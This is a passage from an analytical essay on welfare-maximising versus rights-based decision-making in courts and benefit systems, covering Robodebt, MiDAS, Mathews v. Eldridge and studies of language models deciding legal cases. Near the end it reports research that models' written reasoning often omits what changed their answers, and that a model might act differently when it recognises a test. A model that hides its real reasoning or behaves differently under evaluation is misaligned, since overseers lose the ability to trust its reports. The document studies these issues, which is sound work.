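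The argument from the presumption of innocence is weaker for people who have not been arrested or charged. Blount compares predictive policing to a criminal investigation and points out that police can breach the presumption, as a senior French officer did by publicly declaring a suspect guilty. But the European Court of Human Rights distinguishes voicing a suspicion from declaring guilt, and a forecast is neither a statement of suspicion nor a declaration of guilt about a past crime. Even in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), where the Court objected to police keeping the DNA of unconvicted people, it relied on the right to privacy.

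Sommerer would change the rule instead of stretching it, by adopting a wider presumption of innocence that covers police who act on a prediction about an individual. Its fixed standard of certainty would force a legislature to say how many harmless people it is willing to have stopped or jailed. She also warns that tools built for prevention spread to punishment, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consult COMPAS at sentencing. However, calling her rule a presumption of innocence hides the difference between a charge and a forecast. A defendant can answer a charge by showing that he did not commit the crime, but nobody can show that he will not commit one next year. Limits on what the police may do with a forecast, such as the European Union's ban on some kinds of individual crime prediction, would protect people better than a right to disprove the forecast.

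### Are human judges any better?

In "Fairness, accountability and transparency" (2019), the legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that the usual complaints about algorithms in criminal justice apply even more urgently to the people who make these decisions now. Judges can be biased, they are hard to hold responsible for their mistakes, and nobody can inspect their reasoning. Chiao thinks it is useful to ask whether an algorithm would improve on them, and he expects the answer to vary from case to case.

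Plenty of evidence supports his description of judges. A paper co-written by the economist Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York simulation, reports that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge is inconsistent from one day to the next. Rigid rules can be bad too, even without machine learning. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes an American bail schedule that tied release to the ability to pay and so kept large numbers of poor people locked up on minor charges. A court decree ended that practice, but officials still decided similar cases differently afterwards.

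Chiao's reply defeats the argument that a court should reject a score merely because it makes mistakes. But his test also has to count against algorithms that fail it, as the PSA did in Dane County. It also does not answer the objection that the state should not jail unconvicted people on a forecast at all. If jailing them on a forecast is wrong, it is also wrong when the forecast is a judge's hunch. More accurate forecasts would reduce the number of people wronged, but they would not give the state a right to detain the rest.

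The field evidence gives little reason to credit or blame optimisation for most of what happened. In Kentucky, the early rise in releases faded because judges stopped following the recommendations, although the law still required the score. In Dane County, the predictions were weak and bail changed few people's behaviour. The self-confirming patrols result from the choice to predict arrests, which exclude burglaries that the police missed. None of these tools came close to maximising welfare, because they left out jail's effects on the people held there.

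Much of the racial gap in Broward County might come from unequal policing, which would again be a fault in the target. But Corbett-Davies and his colleagues' proof shows that even with perfect estimates of each person's risk of committing a violent crime, a court that wanted to prevent as many such crimes as possible would jail harmless people at a higher rate in any group with more high-risk members. Judges who ignored the score would produce the same gap if they pursued the same aim.

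## Automated benefit decisions: what happened to hearings and proof

Judges can ignore a bail score, but when governments automated decisions about welfare benefits, the software's findings often took effect unless the person affected disproved them. American courts weigh the value of a hearing against the burden of providing it when they decide whether such a person must get one before the decision takes effect, so benefits law already contains a small version of the welfarist method.

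### A hearing before the money stops

In the late 1960s, a landlady in New York wrongly told welfare officials that her tenant's husband visited every night. They stopped the tenant's benefits, and she waited four months for a hearing. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that she could not pay the rent while she waited, so she and her four small children lost their apartment, and the children fell ill for lack of food.

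The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off. New York City had been giving recipients seven days' notice and letting them send a written statement to a senior official, but they could not appear in person or question witnesses. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a mistake could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Many recipients also could not write well enough to argue on paper, and those who could had no way to respond to the points the official thought important. The Court therefore required notice with reasons, a chance to speak and to cross-examine witnesses, a lawyer if the recipient could find one, and an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the law and the evidence at the hearing.

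Brennan accepted that this would cost money, since the state could seldom recover what it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing. He thought the recipients' need outweighed the expense. Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the government would have to go on paying people it believed were cheating. He also objected that nothing in the majority's weighing of interests indicated "what tomorrow's balance will be".

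Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government. A state agency had sent a disabled worker a questionnaire, read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he had recovered. It invited him to reply in writing and then ended his benefits. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won, but he would wait more than a year for it. The Court held that this procedure was enough. It told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost.

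### The test as arithmetic

Let e₀ be the risk of a wrongful cut-off under the existing procedure and e₁ the risk with an extra safeguard. Let L be the harm that a wrongful cut-off does, and K the cost of the safeguard per case. The safeguard is worth having when:

(e₀ − e₁) × L > K

Suppose a hearing costs $400, including benefits paid in the meantime to people who turn out to be ineligible. If it cuts the risk of error from 12 to 6 per cent, and a wrongful cut-off does $20,000 of harm to a destitute family, the hearing prevents $1,200 of expected harm, well above its cost. For a disabled worker with some savings, the harm might be only $5,000, and if doctors' reports already settle most disability cases, a hearing might cut the risk only from 12 to 10 per cent. It would then prevent $100 of expected harm, less than its cost. The Court distinguished the two cases on roughly these grounds.

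But it had no agreed figure for the risk of error. The parties offered three reversal rates for the same system. The next table assumes that a hearing would prevent half the errors and that each error causes $8,000 of harm.

| Reversal rate | What it measures | Harm prevented per case | Worth $400? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | Cases that people appealed after the agency had reconsidered them | $2,344 | Yes |
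| 12.2% | All decisions to deny benefits | $488 | Yes |
| 3.3% | The same, without mistakes that the agency corrected when it reconsidered | $132 | No |

The Court thought the first figure overstated the problem, presumably because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if an agency holds hearings only for people who ask, what matters is the error rate among those people, which is probably above average. The Court expected most people to ask if their benefits continued until the hearing, however, and that would lower the rate. It called the statistics relevant but not controlling. People could submit new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

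The harm was just as uncertain. The majority reasoned that disabled workers might have savings, relatives with jobs or other public aid, although it reported in a footnote that their households' median liquid assets were $940. Brennan, now dissenting, noted that Eldridge's home had been foreclosed on and his furniture repossessed, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

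A welfare maximiser that could estimate L for each person would give a hearing to claimants like Eldridge and perhaps deny one to a claimant with a rich spouse. Tailoring procedure to the person would protect those with the most to lose here, whereas in criminal trials, tailoring the standard of proof took protection away from the man with a high risk score. However, identifying the claimants with the most to lose would take time and money.

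### What the inequality leaves out

The best-known criticism of the test is *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw. He argued that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the question of which values due process exists to serve. Dignity and equality are two values that the three factors leave out.

Suppose the files are always right, so a hearing would never change the result. Then e₀ − e₁ is zero, and the inequality gives no reason to hold a hearing that costs anything. Someone who thinks, like Duff, that the state should call people to answer before it acts against them would still think it wrong to decide Eldridge's case without letting him speak. *Goldberg* had at least mentioned the nation's commitment to the "dignity and well-being" of everyone within its borders.

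The test takes no account of equality because it uses an average. One procedure might make mistakes in 6 per cent of cases for everyone. Another, conducted in writing, might make them in 2 per cent of cases for people who write well and 18 per cent for the quarter who do not. Both have an average error rate of 6 per cent, so they count as equally good under the test. A welfarist who gives priority to the worst off could correct this by assigning a larger L to people who struggle with writing, but would still have no reason to value a hearing that changed neither the decision nor how anyone felt.

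Lawson, Ferguson and Montero defend the Court in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!*, arguing that it did not mean to offer a formula. They point out that the three factors share no common unit and that the list came from the government's own brief. In their view, the list is a guide to what lawyers should argue about, and the court still has to judge what is fair. This answers the criticism that the Court's arithmetic was bad, but it also makes the test a weaker precedent for a machine that has to produce a number.

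*Adaptable Due Process* argues that changes since *Goldberg* may require courts to reweigh the factors. More recipients now have jobs and may have to miss work to attend a hearing. Legal aid has shrunk, and agencies cut people off through automated decisions that are difficult to challenge.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had earned more than they had reported to the benefits agency. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave yearly totals. The software divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

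Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. She gets a demand for A$5,850 although she reported everything correctly.

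Before the scheme, a mismatch between tax and benefit records was a reason to investigate, and officials could ask employers for payslips. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes by finding payslips several years old. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the agency could rely on their average income. The agency went from sending about 20,000 letters a year to sending up to 20,000 a week.

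Some people appealed and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge his decisions in court, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other recipients never learned of them. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato brought a test case with the help of a legal aid office. The agency had demanded about A$2,750 from her, but when it recalculated the debt from her actual pay, she owed A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her original debt was invalid.

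According to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), which approved a settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It repaid or cancelled these debts and added A$112 million in compensation. Some of the people may have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law.

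### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and could later ask them to prove what they had spent. The law had always placed the burden of proof on parents, but most never had to meet it. From 2013, a model trained on earlier cases helped choose which parents would have to. It gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to officials, who did not learn why the model had selected those applications. One factor it used was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. In 2020, the country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

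The tax authority then applied an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the state pays 90 per cent, and a mother can prove she paid only half of her €1,000 share. She has shown €9,500 of costs, which would entitle her to €8,550 of the €9,000 she received. Under a proportionate rule she would repay €450, but the tax authority asked for all €9,000. It also stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agency they used.

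Parents could appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until it changed its interpretation of the law in October 2019. By then a lawyer for parents at one agency, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament had spent years uncovering the facts. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report from December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the cabinet resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 and offered each at least €30,000.

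The model helped decide whose papers officials would check, and its use of nationality made that selection unfair, but the ruinous bills came from a rule that officials chose and judges approved.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency gave a computer system more power than either of these. From October 2013 to the late summer of 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, could find people guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Fraud in Michigan law requires an intention to mislead. Staff had previously gathered evidence from the worker and the employer to decide whether the worker had that intention.

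MiDAS instead searched for mismatches between a worker's claims and an employer's records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. It sent a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and allowed ten days for a reply. If the person did not reply, it recorded fraud. The worker then owed the benefits, interest, and a penalty of up to four times the benefits. The state could take this money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when it did.

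Workers who reached an administrative judge often won. Lawyers and a university law clinic noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 led the agency to review its decisions. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court ruling that let claims against officials go ahead, cites an error rate of 93 per cent in a review of about 22,000 findings. In a fuller count in 2017, the agency found that it had wrongly decided 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 cases the system handled alone and 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 in which staff played some part. It refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed the workers to sue the state for violating due process, and the state settled for a further $20 million.

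On these figures, the *Mathews* inequality clearly favours human review, provided that the difference between the 85 and 44 per cent error rates came from the staff's work and not from easier cases. Involving staff would then have removed 41 percentage points of error, making human review worth up to $410 a case for each $1,000 of harm that a false finding of fraud does. Most of these penalties did far more than $1,000 of harm.

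### Was welfare the target?

None of these systems was designed to maximise welfare, though they are often cited as reasons not to let machines optimise. Australia's 2015 budget counted on well over a billion dollars of savings from Robodebt. The Dutch model was built to detect incorrect applications, and MiDAS to detect mismatches that might be fraud. Robodebt and MiDAS were not optimisers in any technical sense, since dividing annual income by 26 and comparing records are fixed rules. Yeung and Harkens (2023) argue that developers of criminal justice software settle constitutional questions through seemingly technical choices. Robodebt's averaging shows the same thing in benefits, because a simple calculation moved the burden of proof to recipients.

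That line would have scored very differently against a savings target than against a welfare target. Suppose an agency demands A$2,000 from each of 100 poor people, half the demands are mistaken, and everybody pays. Measured by savings, this is a gain of A$200,000. But if a dollar matters three times as much to the people paying as to the average taxpayer, each payment produces a gain of 2,000 and a loss of 6,000. The net harm is then 400,000, not counting the fear and shame.

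On these figures, correct demands do as much direct harm as mistaken ones. A welfarist would need another reason to collect real debts, such as discouraging false claims or keeping taxpayers willing to fund benefits. Mistaken demands do not discourage false claims, since honest people get them too, as with Kaplow's random parking tickets. A welfare maximiser that counted everyone's losses would therefore have stopped Robodebt. It might also have forgiven poor people's real debts while collecting identical debts from better-off people, which few benefit laws allow.

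So the three cases are weak evidence against welfare as a goal. They are much stronger evidence against the common assumption that whoever estimates welfare will be impartial. The figures for e₀ and L would have come from the agencies, which had reasons not to look for their own mistakes. Australian officials had evidence of theirs, in a legal warning and a series of lost appeals. Under *Mathews*, courts should give "substantial weight" to such officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures are fair, which would have harmed claimants in all three places. The cases give most support to rule-based welfarists, because they never relied on officials' figures. A rule that a claimant's silence proves nothing would have stopped most of the MiDAS findings and many Robodebt demands, whatever goal the software had been given.

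### A hearing that nobody can reach

Many of the people who managed to appeal succeeded, but each appeal corrected a single case while the system kept making errors. Mashaw argued in later work on disability benefits that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, and that fairness depends more on how well the whole agency runs. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) applies that idea to food assistance in Missouri, where people lost benefits because they could not get through by phone.

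The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps about 42 million Americans a month to buy food. Applicants must complete an interview, and Missouri told them to ring a call centre for it. Some rang ten or twenty times without reaching anyone. About half of the state's denials were for missing the interview, regardless of whether the person qualified. No written rule refused these people a hearing, but the phone queue was so long that they could not get one. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that this violated due process. Daw and colleagues believe it is the first time a court has found such a violation in an operational system like a call centre.

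Federal guidance on staffing refers to a standard formula, Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back. People who need food do call back, though the assumption may suit a shop, whose customers can go elsewhere. Suppose that 100 new people call each day, staff can interview 80, and three-quarters of those who hang up try again the next day. On the first day 20 people hang up, and 15 of them call back, making 115 calls on the second day. The total rises until it settles at 160 calls a day, whereas Erlang-A would predict only 100. Of those 160 callers, 80 get through, 60 hang up and try again the next day, and 20 hang up and never call back.

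Daw and colleagues built a model that accounts for these return calls, including those from people who have to supply more documents or renew their benefits every six months. They fitted it to court records from four call centres. At one, callers who got through typically waited almost two hours. That centre received about 2,900 calls a day, only about 620 of them from new applicants by the model's estimate. It had 52 staff and would need 194 to bring the average wait below one minute. The standard formula, Erlang-A, gives 125, so an agency that followed it could hire 73 people and still leave applicants waiting.

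Hiring is slow and expensive, so the model also covers other remedies. Missouri had estimated that the call centre needed at least 150 more staff. The model predicts that 50 more would be enough to bring the wait below two minutes if calls also took half as long. With no new staff, calls would have to be 75 per cent shorter. Renewing benefits less often would reduce the number of people shut out, though it may require a change in federal policy.

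This use of optimisation supports due process. The model outputs a number of staff or a length of call, and does not score applicants or decide whether anyone is eligible. It also accounts for the staff time that each extra interview or hearing takes from everyone else in the queue, which the *Mathews* inequality misses when applied to one case at a time. A new safeguard can therefore deny people a hearing if the agency does not pay for the staff to run it.

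The predictions are rough. The court records do not show how many callers gave up for good, so Daw and colleagues tried a range of assumptions. At the centre with the two-hour wait, the model's predictions of the time to answer were off by an average of 27 minutes. Shorter calls could also mean worse interviews and more mistaken denials, which a target based on waiting times would not measure. Because the model works with averages, it cannot estimate the chance that a particular applicant will get through within the 30 days allowed.

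## Do today's language models judge by welfare or by rules?

Missouri's applicants lost their benefits because staff had no time to interview them. A language model could read every file on the day it arrived and draft a decision, so short-staffed courts and agencies have a reason to use one. If the model judged cases by welfare, it would depart from the law whenever that made people better off. It might convict the burglar on weaker evidence if prison would stop him offending again.

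Researchers have tested something close to this prediction by giving language models cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. Only a few details differed between versions of each case.

### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide an appeal based on a real war-crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a precedent, an earlier ruling on the same legal point, supported the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned what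 the defendant was like.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o and got the opposite result. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved in much the same way. Posner and Saran tried rewording their instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but this did not work.

GPT-4o's task was easier than a trial judge's. According to a commentary by Rapoport and a federal judge, GPT-4o received the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion. It did not have to find the relevant law or decide which witnesses to believe.

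### Kansas law or Nebraska law?

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran's second study, reused an experiment about a car accident from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Each judge acted as a Wyoming or South Dakota court. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts look for the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. If two Nebraskans collided in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law, and a South Dakota court should probably apply Nebraska law.

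GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges reportedly did so 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two states. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no mistakes, though some other models did. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann noted that many of the judges who departed from the law awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023), the two reported some bias towards plaintiffs, but none towards the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran warn against treating every departure as lawless, because a loose standard leaves judges some discretion. Posner also doubts that perfect obedience is a virtue in a judge. Law students apply rules rigidly too, and in a 2026 lecture described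 in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Both studies are evidence against the idea that today's models will readily bend the law out of sympathy. They are weaker evidence about whether models judge by welfare, because sympathy is a poor proxy for welfare. A welfare maximiser has little reason to be lenient towards a likeable war criminal, since his likeability does not change how many atrocities his conviction would deter. A rule-based welfarist would also follow precedent in the first case and Wyoming's fixed rule in the second, as the models did.

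### A contract worth breaking

Contract law provides a closer test. Suppose a printer has agreed to print a customer's catalogue, and someone else then offers him a job that would earn him $3,000 more. Breaking the first contract would cost the customer $2,000. If he breaks it and pays her $2,000, she is no worse off and he is $1,000 better off. Economists call this an efficient breach. Anyone who looks only at the two parties' welfare should approve, but someone who thinks a contract is a promise may say the printer should keep it.

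Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which he and Matthew Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice on such cases from five language models. All the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. GPT-5 recommended breach 100 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software, and he and Krzus published the results as a company working paper.

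GPT-5, which never departed from the law in the accident case, always advised breaking the contract. These results are compatible because American law generally lets people break a contract if they pay for the loss. The advice was lawful, but it also made the client money and left the two parties better off overall. To find out which of these features mattered to the answer, researchers would need cases where they don't all occur together. For example, the customer might stand to lose $5,000 under a contract that limits her compensation to $2,000. The printer would still gain $1,000 by breaking it, but the two of them together would be $2,000 worse off. A model that maximised welfare would tell him to keep the contract, while one that maximised his profit would tell him to break it.

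### Harming one to save many

Outside the law, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2024), by Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, gave 15 models a psychological questionnaire that divides utilitarianism into two parts. These are impartial beneficence, the belief that everyone's well-being counts equally, including that of strangers, and instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others. Most of the models strongly endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. If they applied those answers to the sheriff's case, they would count every resident of the town equally but refuse to frame the innocent man.

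Discussion seems to weaken that refusal. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues gave six models dilemmas in which someone could directly harm one person to benefit others. Each model answered alone, and then in discussion in groups of two or three. All six rated the harm as more acceptable in a group. Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people focus more on outcomes. The models shifted because they focused less on moral norms or became more impartial. This may not carry over to legal cases, but it matters to anyone planning to have three models decide together, as appeal judges do, to guard against one model's errors.

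Other experiments suggest that some of these answers do not reflect a settled moral view. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in 2025 that language models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models they tested also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change depending on whether the same choice was framed as acting or refraining. Neither a welfare maximiser nor someone who believed in rights would change their advice because of the wording.

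### Why the answers might differ

Posner attributes the models' formalism to their training data. Judicial opinions give the "official story" of a case, in which rules and precedents produce the result, and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. In the war-crimes experiment, the judges' decisions followed the defendant's character rather than precedent, but their written reasons cited precedent and never mentioned character. A model trained on those reasons would learn that precedent drove the decisions.

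A moral dilemma such as whether to push one man off a bridge to save five gives the number of lives at stake but no statute, and people who write about such dilemmas argue over whether to decide by the numbers. A model trained on both legal and moral writing may give legal answers to legal questions and moral answers to moral ones. People do this too, and in Rawls's scheme one person could be both judge and legislator without contradiction. A model's verdicts are therefore weak evidence of how it would advise a parliament rewriting the standard of proof.

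### What developers tell their models

Companies also train their models to follow written principles. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes the rule of law and legitimate authority in a long list of values for the model to weigh, alongside privacy, fairness and people's well-being. When Claude judges whether someone's power is legitimate, Anthropic wants it to consider whether they gained that power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether they use it openly.

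The constitution also absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone build weapons that could kill large numbers of people or seize illegitimate and extreme power over society. Like Nozick's side constraints, these prohibitions limit what Claude may do but don't require it to stop others from doing the same things. But they cover catastrophes. In most other cases Anthropic prefers judgement to fixed rules, so a defendant's right to a hearing would be one important consideration among several.

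The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models from pursuing any goal as an end in itself beyond those that follow from their instructions. In it, OpenAI also commits not to let people use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. A model that followed the Model Spec would not maximise welfare in court unless someone with the right authority told it to. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) would give law a larger role, and explores how developers could design AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods of reasoning.

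A court can learn from these documents what the companies are aiming for, but they are weak evidence of how a model will handle a real file, because training may not produce the intended behaviour and users add their own instructions. In Rizner's experiment, a one-line instruction to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21. Both models came out before the January constitution, so the result does not test it.

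### When the model changes its mind

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to decide the questions behind two recent U.S. Supreme Court cases, one on abortion and one on race in university admissions. The two models largely agreed, but their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers raised objections that any first-year law student could think of, both models reversed themselves in every case, which in a courtroom would give a large advantage to whichever lawyer spoke last.

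Both models are now old, and current ones may be harder to sway. The accident case also had an answer that a careful reader could work out from the materials, whereas lawyers have argued about abortion and the Constitution for decades. It makes sense that a model can answer the first kind of question consistently and the second inconsistently. But the hard questions are also the ones where a judge's view of what is good for people can most influence the result.

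Coan and Surden propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a value judgement removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. Their conclusion would still apply if models improved. If a judge hands an abortion case to a model, somebody still has to choose the model and decide whether to ask what the Constitution's words originally meant or how courts have since applied them. That choice may settle the case in advance.

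In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that language models are not yet fit to interpret law for judges. They re-examined examples published by supporters of this use and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could alter the outcome. They call this the reliability gap. There is also an epistemic gap, because a method can give repeatable results and still measure the wrong thing.

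GPT-5's perfect score suggests that the reliability gap can close, at least for one well-defined question, but it does less to address the epistemic gap. Grimmelmann and his colleagues stress that people accept a judge's opinion partly because it shows someone working from the legal sources to a conclusion. A model can produce equally persuasive text without doing that work. A litigant who only wants the right answer may not mind, but one who wants to appeal needs to know which step to challenge.

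Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make an objection that would apply even if a model could accurately predict what ordinary people think a word means. Some American judges read statutes according to the ordinary meaning of their words, and one has consulted chatbots about whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". If a sign bans vehicles from a park and the model predicts that 60 per cent of people would call a bicycle a vehicle, someone still has to decide whether 60 per cent is enough, and whether it matters that the council put up the sign to keep out traffic fumes.

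Pruss and Allen also deny that crowdsourcing the meaning of a law makes it more democratic. The people whose words trained the model were chatting online or writing advertisements, and never had a chance to vote on whether to allow bicycles in the park. This applies the proceduralist objection to the meaning of words instead of a welfare function. The objection would count equally against a judge who settled the case with an opinion poll. Pruss and Allen would probably accept that, since they criticise the whole attempt to turn legal interpretation into an empirical question.

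### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Coan and Surden are more hopeful about modest uses, such as research and editing in overloaded lower courts. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts hold about 82 per cent of a national backlog of 2.26 million cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report a randomised trial there of JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups:

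- The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work.
- The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- The third got the general course without JudgeGPT.

Access without the targeted training achieved much less, since judges who had the training used the tool about four times as much as those who had access without it. Districts with more judges who had the training also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments stayed the same or improved a little. Mehmood and colleagues found little sign of new bias in how judges wrote about gender or religion. The judges did not report working longer hours.

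The gain in cases is less certain than the gain in use. The researchers assigned individual judges at random, but the court records count cases by district, so the estimate compares districts that happened to have different shares of trained judges. A low appeal rate is also a weak test of justice, because people may accept a wrong decision they can't afford to fight, as benefit claimants in Michigan and Australia often had to. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the judicial system about $38.50, and at least $10 on cautious assumptions. The estimate is based on the cost of the extra judges the country would otherwise have needed, which is a sensible way to measure savings but doesn't measure whether the right people won.

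Human judges still made the decisions, so the trial could not show whether JudgeGPT would judge by welfare or by rules. According to the chat logs, they used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The targeted training led them to use it more for summarising and improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. A model could also influence a verdict through its answers to those questions, without deciding the case. If a judge asks what counts as dishonest intent, and the model gives a slightly broader definition when the defendant seems dangerous, she may convict him believing she has only applied the law. Neither the number of cases resolved nor the appeal rate would reveal this.

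### How to find hidden welfare reasoning

Asking a model for its reasons is unlikely to reveal whether it judges by welfare or by rules. Posner observes that a model can give plausible legal arguments that did not produce its decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested a similar problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Judges are no more forthcoming, and Spamann and Kloehn discovered the effect of sympathy on them only because they had varied the defendant.

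The same method could test whether welfare affects a model's verdicts. Researchers could give a model 1,000 copies of the burglar's file with identical evidence. In 500 copies, they would add that the local prison runs a programme that halves reoffending, and in the other 500 that it has no such programme. The programme has no bearing on whether he committed the burglary. If the model convicted in 150 cases without the programme and 225 with it, something other than proof would be affecting its verdicts, whatever reasons it gave.

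Telling the model that burglary had doubled in the town would be a poor test, because it might treat the news as evidence about who was likely to be guilty. Telling it that the man has three small children would make it hard to separate the effect of welfare from that of sympathy. A better study would vary several consequences, some emotive and some not, and check whether verdicts followed the size of the benefit. It would also vary the strength of the evidence, because a maximiser that gave benefits moderate weight would change its verdicts mostly in cases where guilt was uncertain. With or without the prison programme, it would convict a man who was 99 per cent likely to be guilty and acquit one who was 5 per cent likely.

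Even this test could miss a model that behaves differently when it recognises an experiment. Researchers can partly address this by using real files with small alterations, or by finding the model's internal signals that track consequences and checking whether the verdict changes when they suppress them. They would also need to include cases that the law doesn't settle. Posner and Saran's accident case had a correct answer, so a model that prefers good outcomes only when the rules leave the matter open would have scored 100 per cent on it.

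## Can rights be built into a system that optimises?

If such tests showed that a model convicted more burglars when the local prison ran a good programme, its developers might respond by building defendants' rights into the system. They could penalise violations heavily when the system scores its options, forbid violations outright, base decisions on several moral theories, or allow the system to optimise only within the law.

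### A price on violations

The simplest design subtracts a penalty for each right that a decision violates. Let W be total welfare, V the number of violations and λ the weight on each one. The system chooses the option with the highest value of:

W − λ × V

In the sheriff's case, refusing to frame the innocent man means 180 expected deaths, and framing him means one, a gain of 179 lives. If the penalty λ is 500, framing him scores 179 − 500 = −321, so the system refuses. If the riot would kill 2,000 people, the score is 1,999 − 500 = +1,499, and the system frames him. Raising λ to 5,000 protects him again, but not if the forecast rises to 6,000 deaths. Small benefits can also add up to more than the penalty. If convicting him reassured 60 million people, and each person's relief counted for a ten-thousandth as much as saving a life, the total gain would be 6,000, which exceeds even a penalty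 of 5,000.

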